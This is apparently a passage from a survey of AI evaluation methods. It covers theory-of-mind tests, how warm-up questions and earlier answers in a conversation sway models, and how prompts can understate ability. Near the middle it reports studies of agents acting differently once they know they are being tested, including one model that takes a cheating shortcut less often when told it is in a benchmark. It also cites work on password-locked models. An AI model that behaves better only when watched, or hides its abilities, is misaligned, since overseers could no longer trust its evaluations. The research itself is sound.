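More reasoning helps only if some of it concerns what the character in the story knows. Models with built-in reasoning still made many mistakes on SimpleToM, whose stories look less like the classic tests. GPT-5 got more than a third of the behaviour questions wrong, and OpenAI's o1 scored 58.8% at its normal effort setting and 60.2% at high effort. Gong and colleagues likewise suggest that built-in reasoning may not be effective for theory-of-mind tasks.

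Psychologists also distinguish two skills in people: knowing what someone believes and using that knowledge. Saxena and colleagues cite clinical research on people who can identify others' beliefs but have trouble using them to predict what others will do. If these people do better when someone reminds them of the relevant belief, that shows what they can do with support. This is useful to know, but it doesn't mean they have the second skill, and they will often have to manage without a reminder.

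### What each score supports

The reminder score is evidence that GPT-4o usually predicts a character's behaviour correctly once a prompt has drawn attention to what the character knows. The plain score is evidence that, without this help, it predicts correctly only about half the time on these stories. Neither score shows whether GPT-4o has theory of mind in general.

On the first reading, the evaluator can also say that the plain test understated the model's ability to make the step from knowledge to behaviour, provided that the gain doesn't come from a pattern in the answers. On the second reading, the evaluator can say that the model often fails to consider what people know unless prompted. By the calculation in the previous section, GPT-4o would have considered it unprompted about 60% of the time (49.5 / 82.8), if the reminder changed nothing else.

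The score with help is the relevant one for judging the risk of misuse, since a malicious user can also ask preliminary questions. The score without help is the better guide to how an assistant will treat someone like Matt.

A developer could narrow the difference by building the help into the product. Gu and colleagues tried this with a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to every request. Telling models to consider everyone's mental state had little effect on GPT-4o, whose behaviour score went from 49.5% to 47.3%. Adding an instruction to think about what each person is or isn't aware of raised that score to 68.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 88.9%. If a product always includes such an instruction, the score with the instruction is the one that describes how the product will behave.

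## Why can the same warm-up question help in one test and hurt in another?

On SimpleToM, reminding a model of what a character knew usually raised its score. Two experiments from 2026 tried a similar warm-up on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, using a psychology test called the Director Task. In August, first asking a model what another person could see made its next answer right much more often. In October, three of the same researchers and some new colleagues found that such a question could make the next answer wrong much more often.

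### The small candle

In the version for people, a participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a grid of slots, and the director can't see into some of them. The participant moves objects at the director's request. Suppose the director asks for "the small candle", and the smallest candle is in a slot that only the participant can see into. Under the rules, only objects both people can see are part of the game, so the participant should choose the smallest candle that both can see.

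Psychologists call reaching for the hidden candle an egocentric error. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which young children made this error 52% of the time and adults 24%.

A participant can make a mistake by misjudging what the director sees, or by judging it correctly but not using that knowledge. Asking beforehand what the director sees seems a natural way to tell which happened.

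### August 2026: more correct moves

Zhang and colleagues used pictures of coloured, lettered blocks on a table, with a director on the far side. A partition hides one of three blocks from the director but not from the model. In one scene, the partition hides the large block, and the director asks the model to move the largest block to the right. The director sees only the small and medium blocks, so the model should move the medium one.

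The researchers tested nine models on 12 such scenes, using three separate prompts for each scene. The first prompt contained the question of which blocks the director could see, the second contained the question of which block to move, and the third contained both questions in that order. They ran each prompt three times and took the majority result.

The models listed the visible blocks correctly in 71.3% of cases when that was their only task. When they only had to choose a block to move, they chose correctly in 12.0% of cases and chose the hidden block in 77.8%. With both questions in the prompt, they chose correctly in 59.3%. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 12.

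| Model | Move, asked directly | List, in the prompt with both questions | Move, after the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Nearly all the correct direct answers came from Gemini 3.0 Pro, which made no mistakes on any of the prompts. The other eight models together got 1 of 96 moves right when asked directly, and 52 of 96 after the visibility question. Four of them made the same number of correct moves as correct lists, which suggests that they generally used the director's view once they had identified it correctly.

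Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly listed what the director could see in eight scenes but made the right move in only two, so in at least six scenes it gave a correct list and still moved the wrong block. GPT-5.4 never moved the right block, but it also gave only three correct lists when asked both questions, compared with ten when asked only for the list.

Neither poor vision nor a misunderstanding of "largest" can explain the low scores on the direct question. Zhang and colleagues tested seven of the models on versions of the scenes where the partition was gone or the director stood on the model's side of the table. In these versions, the block that looked largest or smallest to the model was also the right answer, and every model picked it in at least 11 of 12 scenes.

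Asking about the director's view raised the scores of five of the nine models from zero to at least 50%, and Kimi K2.6 also improved. An evaluator might conclude that the question is a good way to elicit a model's capability.

### October 2026: more wrong moves

In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a larger version with 160 scenes. Each block has a digit painted on it, and the partition always hides the largest block from the director. In one scene, the model sees blocks 1, 2 and 8. Block 2 is the largest, but the director can't see it. Block 1 is larger than block 8, so the right answer is 1.

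The prompt explained that the director can see a block only when nothing stands in the way, and that the model can see every block. It then asked which blocks the director can see, followed by which block the model would move if the director said "move the largest block". A paired baseline left out the visibility question. The models ran at medium reasoning effort and answered each prompt five times per scene, or 800 times in all.

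| Model | Hidden block, without the question | Hidden block, with the question | Correct block, without | Correct block, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | 90.6% | 81.0% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | 60.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-6-luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | 36.0% | 7.9% |
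| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | 64.6% | 51.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | 56.0% | 55.8% |

The visibility question raised choices of the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points on the six GPT models and by 17 on Qwen3.8-27B. The smallest rise, 11.8 points, has a 95% interval of roughly 9 to 15, so chance can't account for even that one. The models were also mostly right about what the director could see, with between 88% and 97% of the GPT models' lists correct.

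GPT-5.6-terra changed most, moving the correct block nine times in ten without the warm-up question and about once in 16 with it. An evaluator who used only the prompt with both questions would see correct lists followed by wrong moves, and might conclude that the model can't act on another person's view. Guo and colleagues say researchers commonly interpret such a pair of answers this way.

The visibility question made no clear difference to Grok 4.6 or to Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B, probably for different reasons. Grok rarely chose the hidden block under either prompt. Muse Glimmer chose it in a fifth of its replies, but when asked for a list, it had nearly always listed that block as visible to the director, so its mistake came earlier, in judging what the director could see. GPT-6-astra received only the version with the visibility question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies,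 so the question can hardly have harmed it.

### Counting blocks and moving the question

Guo and colleagues then changed one part of the prompt at a time to find what caused the rise. The table shows the change in choices of the hidden block, compared with a prompt with only the request to move.

| Addition to the prompt | GPT-5.6-terra, GPT-6-sol and GPT-5.6-luna | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility question before the request | Rose by 49 to 88 points | Rose by 17 points |
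| Question about how many blocks are on the table | Changed by at most 5.4 points | Fell by 15.3 points |
| Statement of which blocks the director can see | Rose on GPT-6-sol only, by 20.8 points | Fell |
| Visibility question after the request | Rose by 19 to 63 points | Rose |
| Visibility question in an earlier turn of the conversation | Rose by 28 to 95 points | Fell |

The block-counting question shows that answering any question about the scene first is not enough to cause a large rise. The statement gave the models the information a correct list would contain, without asking a question, and had a much smaller effect. So having the director's view in the prompt doesn't explain the large rise by itself, and it matters that the models were asked for that view.

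Putting the visibility question after the request tests whether the written list is the cause, because a list at the end of the reply can't influence a choice at the beginning. The GPT models still chose the hidden block much more often. But the prompt contained both the request and the question, so the models may have worked out the list in their reasoning before replying.

A further comparison changed the target question from which block the model would move to which block the director meant by "the largest block". The visibility question then raised choices of the hidden block by at most 3.6 points. If it had only drawn the models' attention to the hidden block, it should have raised those choices about as much as it did with the original target question.

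On GPT-6-luna, the visibility question reduced choices of the hidden block from 21% to 12% when the model had to say what the director meant, but increased them from 37% to 78% when the model had to choose its own move. The pictures and the warm-up question were the same in both cases, so changing only the target question can reverse a warm-up question's effect.

### Whose largest block?

Guo and colleagues suspected that the visibility question changes how a model understands the request that follows. "The largest block" can mean the largest that the director can see or the largest on the table. If the question leads the model to adopt the second meaning, the model will choose the hidden block, however well it understands the director's view.

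The effects of small wording changes fit this idea. In prompts with the visibility question, the researchers replaced "Which number will you move?" with "Which number does the director want you to move?" All six GPT models then chose the hidden block less often, by 12 to 76 percentage points. Three of them chose it at most 2% of the time, but GPT-6-luna still chose it 63% of the time. When the researchers instead asked for the number on "the block that you will move", four of the models chose the hidden block more often, by 4 to 31 points.

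Two of the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer-30B, return their written reasoning. GPT-6-astra sorted this reasoning by how each model had interpreted "the largest block", and two people who didn't know the hypothesis checked a sample of 36 cases. One agreed with GPT-6-astra's classification in all 36 cases and the other in 34.

Qwen settled on the largest block it could see in 12% of its reasoning without the visibility question and 39% with it. When it had to say what the director meant, it settled on that block once in 800 attempts. After the visibility question, Qwen chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of these cases it had written that the director couldn't see that block. In one, after working out what the director could see, it reasoned that the phrase "likely means the largest among all blocks".

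Without the visibility question, Qwen's choices of the hidden block looked more like ordinary mistakes. In 114 of 199 cases, its written reasoning treated the block as visible to the director, and in most of the rest it didn't mention whether the director could see the block. Adding the question therefore led to more wrong moves and also changed the kind of mistake. However, a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. The GPT models returned no written reasoning, so the only evidence for them is how their moves changed with the prompt's wording.

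A model might also choose the hidden block because it assumes the director knows about that block without currently seeing it, for example after walking around the table. The model could then sensibly think that the director meant the largest block of all. To test this, Guo and colleagues replaced "Which numbered blocks can the director see?" with a question about which blocks the director knows are there.

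All six GPT models then chose the hidden block less often, and GPT-5.6-terra's rate fell from 92% to 6%. But GPT-6-sol, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-6-luna still chose it in 36–47% of replies where they had just left it off the list of blocks the director knew about. An assumption about the director's knowledge therefore can't fully explain these three models' choices, though it might explain those of the other three.

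### Leaving out what the first question covered

Guo and colleagues explain the shift in meaning by comparing it with a finding about how people answer surveys. Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1991) found that when an interviewer introduces two questions together, the first about people's relationship and the second about their life as a whole, people answer the second as if it left the relationship out.

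The usual explanation is that people in conversation avoid repeating themselves and expect others not to ask for the same information twice. If a friend asks how your job is going and then how you are, you will probably talk about something other than your job. You remember the job and may still think it affects how you are, but you assume your friend wants to hear about the rest.

In the October prompt, the visibility question covers the director's view. The next question is about what "you" will move, and by then the prompt has mentioned that the model can see every block. A model that treats the director's view as already dealt with will answer from its own view. If the next question is instead about what the director means, it explicitly refers to the director's view again, so the model has no reason to leave it out. If the prompt simply states which blocks are visible, the model has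 no earlier answer to avoid repeating.

This explanation fits many of the results, but some fit less well. A question about what the director knows covers the director's side of the table just as thoroughly, yet it did far less harm, particularly to GPT-5.6-terra. Perhaps thinking about the director's knowledge makes it obvious that the director can't mean a block they don't know about. Qwen's results also fit less well, because the visibility question misled it when both questions came in one message but helped it when the visibility question came in an earlier turn. The survey finding might lead us to expect this, since the two questions no longer arrive together, but the three GPT models tested this way kept choosing the hidden block.

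The two patterns of answers are similar, but that doesn't show that models follow a conversational norm as people do, although a model trained on human writing could plausibly have learned one. Guo and colleagues did not test people on their version, so their experiment doesn't show whether the visibility question would mislead people too.

### One added sentence

If the models chose the hidden block because the request was ambiguous, removing the ambiguity should stop them. Guo and colleagues added a sentence explaining that the director doesn't know about blocks out of view and so refers only to blocks in view. With the original prompt, between 11% and 83% of the GPT models' replies gave a correct list but still chose the hidden block. With the added sentence, this share fell below 1% for every model tested, including Qwen.

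Each half of the sentence helped, but neither was enough for every model. With only the part about the director's knowledge, 16.3% of GPT-5.6-luna's replies still gave a correct list but chose the hidden block. With only the part about what the director's words refer to, 10.9% of GPT-6-luna's replies did the same. GPT-6-luna also improved by 13 points when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence saying that a computer program had drawn the picture. A small improvement after a prompt change is therefore weak evidence that GPT-6-luna responded to the meaning of the change.

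The added sentence did not remove every kind of mistake. The GPT models moved the correct block in 53–96% of replies, and most of their other choices were the visible block with the largest digit. They may have taken "largest" to refer to the number painted on the block. GPT-5.6-terra scored 70.0% with the visibility question and the added sentence, and 90.8% with neither, so leaving out the warm-up question worked better for this model than trying to repair its effect. These figures come from different runs, but repeated runs of the same prompt differed by much less than this.

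The sentence may also help too much. With it, the model doesn't have to work out how to interpret the director, which could be part of what the test should measure. But people who take the Director Task learn from the procedure that hidden objects are not part of the game, which is a reason to include the sentence. Without an equivalent rule for the model, it is debatable whether choosing the hidden block is an error.

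### What could set the direction

Both experiments tested GPT-5.5. After the visibility question, its correct moves rose from 0 of 12 to 10 of 12 in August but fell from 92.9% to 79.9% in October, so a difference between the models can't explain the reversal.

The two experiments started from very different scores, but that difference can't explain why the October question did harm. Starting scores can matter because a model that is always wrong can only improve, while one that is right 93% of the time has much more room to get worse. Without the October question, though, GPT-6-luna moved the correct block only 36.0% of the time, so it had plenty of room to improve, yet its score fell to 7.9% with the question.

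The models may also have done more of the reasoning unprompted in October. Zhang and colleagues describe their direct question as a test without chain-of-thought. Guo and colleagues let every model reason at medium effort, and their prompt explained when the director can see a block, which hints that the director's view matters. Qwen worked out that view in 751 of 800 attempts even when the prompt didn't ask for it.

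If GPT-5.5 did the same in October but not in August, the visibility question would have supplied something missing in August but added little in October except a reason to misread the request. Both effects could also have occurred in both experiments, with the helpful one larger in August and the harmful one larger in October. This explanation would fit the results, but neither experiment tested it.

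Guo and colleagues point to other differences. The August blocks had letters and the models answered with colours, while the October blocks had digits. The scenes and the wording of the prompts also differed. Changing one line of the October request moved GPT-5.6-terra's score by 76 points and GPT-6-sol's by 51, so a small difference in wording could have a large effect. To find the cause, someone would have to give the same models both versions and swap these features one at a time. Until then, an evaluator can't tell from either result whether asking about the director's view will help on a new version of the task.

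### Telling an agent what a test is for

A model may also form an idea of what a whole test is about and change its behaviour accordingly. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied this at OpenAI in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They tested agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking a series of actions. In the tests, an agent must decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. They compared the agents' success rates in these tests with those for similar decisions in production (real use).

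All six models did worse in the tests than in production, whereas the common worry about safety tests is that a model will behave well because it recognises the test. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose. That is only a correlation, so Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the agents. Telling agents only that they were under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the test's objective changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

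A later result seems to conflict with the first of these findings. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post from November (peralice, 2026), reports adding one line to the start of a test that tempts an agent to cheat. The line read "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 then took a shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative. Because the line also mentions what the benchmark measures, Fable 5.2 may have responded to that hint, to learning that it was in a test, or to both.

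These studies measured behaviour rather than capability, so they are not evidence that stating an objective would change a model's score on a maths exam. They do suggest that an evaluator has to treat the two kinds of test differently. Explaining what counts as a correct answer usually makes a failure in a capability test easier to interpret, but in a test of whether an agent heeds warnings without being told to, it could change the behaviour the evaluator wants to observe.

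## How do a model's earlier answers influence its later ones?

In the Director Task, the effect of the visibility question depended on how it related to the next request. But an earlier answer can influence later ones regardless of why the earlier question was asked. This can happen in at least three ways, each of which could lead a model to wrongly answer "yes" to the train question. If the correct answer to each of the last ten questions was "yes", the model may continue the pattern. If it has already said that the passenger has plenty of time, it may stay consistent with that view. If it answered the warm-up question with "16:20", it may build on that mistake.

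The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers usually write the earlier answers themselves and compare the answers the model then gives.

### Repeating a pattern

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models practice examples in which the correct option was always "A". This made the models more likely to answer "A" on the target question, but their written reasoning didn't mention the pattern.

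Models can also be influenced by answers they only appear to have given to earlier questions. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a personality questionnaire with 120 statements, such as "You worry about things", and five possible replies. The models almost never chose option (c), "neither accurate nor inaccurate". When the researchers falsified the conversation so that every earlier answer was (c), GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, up from two or three, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B chose it every time.

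Real conversations are usually more varied. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, studied what happens when a model judges many items in one conversation, which is cheaper than starting a new one for each. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each test item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier judgments. The share of "no" answers among those earlier judgments was 90%, 50% or 10%.

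In 15.3% of the comparisons, the model's most common verdict differed from its verdict in a fresh conversation. The rate was about 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Random variation probably explains only a small share of these differences, because repeated fresh conversations gave the same verdict about 97% of the time. The average shift was 13.5 percentage points on items where the model's fresh verdicts varied most, and 4.1 points where they never varied. Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as fifty.

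The direction of the shift is much less clear. Temkit concludes that models followed the earlier verdicts and leaned towards "no" overall, but the reported scores suggest a lean towards "yes". The share of "no" answers fell by 11.3 points after a history of mostly "no" and by 10.1 points after a balanced history, and the share of "yes" answers rose by 5.3 points after a history of mostly "yes". In a separate test on code, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a higher probability after either kind of one-sided history. AMEL is therefore good evidence that earlier judgments change later ones, but not that models copy them.

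### Staying consistent with a stated view

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to say yes or no to 56 controversial claims, such as that employers should be allowed to monitor their staff. Each model gave its less common answer to a claim less than 5% of the time. When the conversation showed the model as having already taken the side opposite its usual one, 28% of its answers switched to that side, compared with 18% when the user had taken that side instead.

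In that experiment the model answered the same question again. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested whether an answer also affects the answer to a different question about the same thing, for example "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" The study used 22 models that anyone can download and 3,600 pairs of questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups. Armstrong fixed the first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measured how the probabilities for the second changed. The two conversations differed only in that one token, so it must have caused the change.

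Armstrong then looked for the cause inside the models using ablation, which removes one part of a computation to see what depends on it. Armstrong first recorded each model's hidden state just after "Yes" and just after "No". The difference between the two states is a direction, a particular combination of the state's numbers that rise or fall together. Averaging these differences over many questions gave one direction for each model. While the model processed the conversation, Armstrong held its state at a fixed value along that direction across a range of layers, whichever answer had come first, and let the rest of the state vary.

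Removing this direction left at most 17% of the first answer's effect in any model, compared with at least 75% for a random direction. The models evidently store the earlier answer in much the same form whether the question is about chess or tomatoes.

The effect of an earlier answer on a later one varies a great deal between models. The table shows the average change in the probability of "yes" to the second question, and how often a first "yes" made a second "yes" more likely.

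| Model | Average change | Pairs pulled the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71 points | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 points | 56% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9 points | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6 points | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 points | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 17 points | 12% |

A model's answers can also be consistent when an earlier answer pushes a later one in the opposite direction. For example, a model that has called a tomato a fruit can consistently deny that it is a vegetable. But all the models got the same questions, so the meaning of the questions can't explain why earlier answers always pulled one model's later answers in the same direction and hardly ever did so for another. Training to follow instructions seems to matter. Armstrong compared three models before and after such training, and pulls in the same direction became less common in all three.

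The instructions in the prompt can matter just as much. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's answers shifted the same way in 12% of pairs when the system prompt told it to answer as an adult taking an opinion survey, and in 81% when the system prompt called it a helpful assistant.

Consistency with earlier answers can also help or hurt a model on questions that have a correct answer. In an experiment from *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a model received a note recommending an answer. When the model had first answered wrongly and that attempt was no longer in the conversation, a note that only named the right answer corrected 80.2% of the mistakes. When the model could see its own earlier reasoning, the same kind of note corrected only 23.3%. Adding a sound explanation to the note raised that figure to 71.4%.

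The earlier reasoning protected correct answers in the same way. Without it, 28–40% of them ended up wrong after bad advice. With it, 1.9% did when the advice came without an explanation, and 20.5% when it came with a false one. Most of this protection remained when the reasoning appeared as a quotation rather than as the model's own. The model may therefore keep its answer largely because the input contains an argument for it, not because it gave that answer earlier.

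### Building on an earlier mistake

Nam and colleagues also tested the same three models on 43 problems about shapes. They inserted a wrong answer as if the model had given it, usually the model's own most common mistake, and then asked the problem again. Accuracy fell by 37% on average. On coding problems, it fell by 36% after five turns with a failed solution, although the researchers had chosen problems that each model had failed at its first attempt.

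Repeating a wrong answer lowered accuracy further. In three smaller models, one inserted wrong answer lowered accuracy on multiple-choice tests by 10–42%, and five repetitions lowered it by 24–62%. On one set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the researchers picked the inserted answer at random from the three wrong options. After five repetitions, 65–94% of the wrong answers from seven small models matched the inserted one, compared with about a third expected by chance. Models were nearly as susceptible on questions they could answer reliably on their own.

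An early mistake can also make later results wrong even when the model carries out the later steps correctly. If a running total is wrong after ten additions, it will still be wrong after a correct eleventh. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated these carried-over errors from new mistakes. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and in every turn the model had to add one word's number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

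The researchers then replaced the earlier totals with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, so the length of the conversation also reduced accuracy. Earlier mistakes affected larger models too, but not models that reasoned before each answer.

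That protection doesn't extend to every task. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did worse after wrong answers in Nam and colleagues' tests, where it could reason before answering, but only for up to 2,048 tokens. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports tests with the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Models received a wrong draft solution, and the analysis covered cases where they had explicitly judged it incorrect. The Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its usual performance despite recognising the mistake.

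### Does the order of the questions matter?

If earlier answers influence later ones, changing the order of the questions can change the results. This happens in surveys of people too. In a 1997 poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed one about Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when his question came first and 60% when it came second.

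But the share of people who gave the two politicians different ratings was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. Researchers have found the same pattern in 72 sets of survey data. Under this "QQ equality", the answers to two yes-or-no questions disagree equally often whichever question comes first. QQ stands for "quantum question", because a model of judgement that uses mathematics from quantum physics predicts the equality. A much simpler model also predicts it, in which a fixed share of people repeat their first answer and the rest answer the second question independently.

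In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) checked whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 follows the same rule. On 13 of 18 question pairs, the disagreement rates in the two orders differed by more than Kang's tolerance of two percentage points. The order clearly mattered, but the result does little to explain why.

In a survey, a figure of 50% reflects differences between people. This model, by contrast, gave one answer a probability above 99% at most of Kang's measurement points on 17 of the 18 pairs. A change of order can flip such an answer, and many mechanisms could cause that. On 13 of the pairs, the model answered with the letter A or B. Swapping which letter stood for which answer changed the verdict on four of them, so part of the apparent order effect came from the letters. In Armstrong's study, the same model's response to its earlier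 answers changed with the system prompt, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about models in general.

Question order affects some models more than others. Sandhan and colleagues presented their personality questionnaire in three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo were stable across all three, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the questions were grouped.

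Yet Sandhan and colleagues found that the two GPT models' profiles changed the most between a continuous conversation and separate ones. A model can therefore give the same results in every order and still be strongly influenced by its earlier answers. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so an evaluator would have to repeat the check on current ones.

### From opinions to questions with a correct answer

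Most of the evidence about patterns and order comes from questions about opinions, personality and borderline judgments. These questions often have no correct answer, so a changed answer doesn't show a loss of ability. They also give the model little information on which to base an answer, whereas a maths problem contains what the model needs to solve it. The size of these effects is therefore a poor guide to how much a score on a capability test would change.

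The effects are most likely to carry over to questions near the limit of a model's ability. AMEL found the largest shifts where the model was already uncertain. In Armstrong's study, about two thirds of the second answers had a probability of at least 99% when the question was asked alone, and even a strong influence may not reverse such an answer. A model is easier to sway when it gives two options similar probabilities, as it might on a hard chemistry question, and such questions often determine which of two models scores higher.

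Earlier questions on unrelated facts may do little harm. In one part of AMEL, Temkit replaced 50 balanced judgments with 50 questions like "What is the capital of France?" and their answers. GPT-4.1 Nano's shift on code reviews fell from 30 points to 5, and chance could explain the remaining 5. Llama 3.2 3B's shift fell from 45 points to 18.

The experiments with inserted mistakes are directly relevant to capability, but they are harsher than most tests. Few evaluators show a model five identical wrong answers and then ask the same question again. They might do something similar by letting a model retry in the same conversation, or by asking a series of questions that each depend on the one before. In the second case, a low score on the later questions may result from a single early mistake.

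### Fresh conversations, random order and balanced answers

Starting a fresh conversation for each question prevents the other questions in the test from influencing the answer, so a mistake on one can't spread to the next and no pattern can build up. Temkit recommends this for judgments with serious consequences, although it costs more. Each conversation still includes anything the evaluator puts in every prompt, such as practice examples. A warm-up question and its target question have to share a conversation, but each pair can have its own.

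Randomising the order of questions leaves the influence of earlier answers in place but stops it from consistently favouring particular questions. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, half with the answer "yes", and a model knows the answers to 80 of them. On the other 20, scattered through the test, it repeats its previous answer. If all the "yes" questions come first, repeating is nearly always right and the model scores close to 100%. If "yes" and "no" questions alternate, repeating is usually wrong and the score is about 83%. In a random order, repeating is right about half the time, so the average score is 90%, the same as if the model had guessed on those 20. A single random order used for every model is still a fixed order, so evaluators need to test several orders to see how much the score depends on the order.

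Balancing the answers means making each option correct equally often. This removes the advantage of always choosing "A" or "no". It also removes the pattern in practice examples that misled the models in Turpin and colleagues' experiment. In tests with lettered answers, evaluators can also swap which letter stands for which answer, as Kang did.

Models can give different verdicts in a shared conversation than in fresh ones, even when items with expected "yes" and "no" answers are mixed. Temkit had three small models judge 21 items in a single conversation. In a fixed order from good to borderline to bad, the share of "no" answers rose from 7% to 100%, but this is weak evidence that earlier answers influenced later ones, because the items themselves got worse. When Temkit mixed the items, the verdicts no longer drifted, but they differed from those in fresh conversations by an average of 11.6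 points. In the fixed order, the average difference was 1.5 points, which could reflect chance or shifts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

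## How far can a casually chosen prompt understate a model's ability?

Even in a fresh conversation, where earlier answers can't distort the score, a poorly suited prompt can lower it by anywhere from almost nothing to well over half of what the model could achieve. The shortfall tends to be small when a recent model answers a simple question with a competent prompt. It can be large when a task takes many steps, when the model lacks a tool or room to reason, or when nobody checks why the model failed.

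### What a failure proves

In 2020 Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented extensively with GPT-3, observed that sampling a model's answers can prove that it knows something but not that it doesn't. GPT-3 might fail because the prompt was badly written, contained too few examples, or was run with unsuitable sampling settings.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if at least one reasonable prompt leads it to exhibit the capability, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, a prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional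 translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

One good prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but to show that the model lacks it, an evaluator would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

No evaluator can do that, but some failures are much better evidence than others. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can plan a complicated train journey. If it can, a casual prompt brings out the ability 60% of the time and a careful one 95% of the time. If it can't, it passes by luck 2% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these chances that the model has the ability:

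| Result of the test | Chance that the model can plan the journey |
|---|---|
| Pass under the casual prompt | 97% |
| Failure under the casual prompt | 29% |
| Failure under the careful prompt | 5% |

A model that passes almost certainly has the ability, but one that fails under the casual prompt still has almost a one-in-three chance of having it. Trying more prompts helps if they fail for unrelated reasons. If five casual prompts each have an independent 60% chance of revealing the ability when it is present, failure on all five lowers the chance that the model has it to about 1%. But if all five prompts set the same token limit, and that limit is what stops the model, five failures provide little more evidence than one.

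A pass is stronger evidence than a failure only if lucky passes are rare. A pass on a single yes-or-no question proves little, because the model could have guessed the answer. Even across the five journey tests, a model without the ability has about a 10% chance of passing at least one.

### Failures with other causes

Many failures have ordinary causes that an evaluator could find by reading the model's responses. The train question, in which a passenger wants coffee from a café that shuts five minutes before the train arrives, could go wrong in at least six ways:

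| Cause | What happens |
|---|---|
| Answer format | The prompt demands an immediate "yes" or "no" from a model that can only do the sum in writing. |
| Token limit | The model works out the arrival time but runs out of tokens before it answers. |
| Misread instruction | The model takes the question to be about coffee on board the train. |
| Refusal | The passenger mentions a bomb scare at the station, and a safety filter blocks the reply. |
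| Missing tool | The arrival time is on a web page that the model has no means of opening. |
| Software fault | The connection breaks, and the grader records the empty reply as a wrong answer. |

Earlier sections gave examples of some of these, such as GPT-5.6-sol's low score in competition maths with its reasoning off and the models that misread whose "largest block" the director meant.

Refusals matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, where the questions resemble those that developers train a model not to answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the safeguards on a released product can obscure what the model could do without them. Outside evaluators can more easily tell refusal from inability if they can read the model's written reasoning or test a "helpful-only" version,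 which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Missing tools are another common cause of understated ability. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, has observed that models which fail when given only the question often succeed with tools and better supporting software (cited by Gringras and Salahshoor). Even irrelevant details in the prompt can lower a score. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

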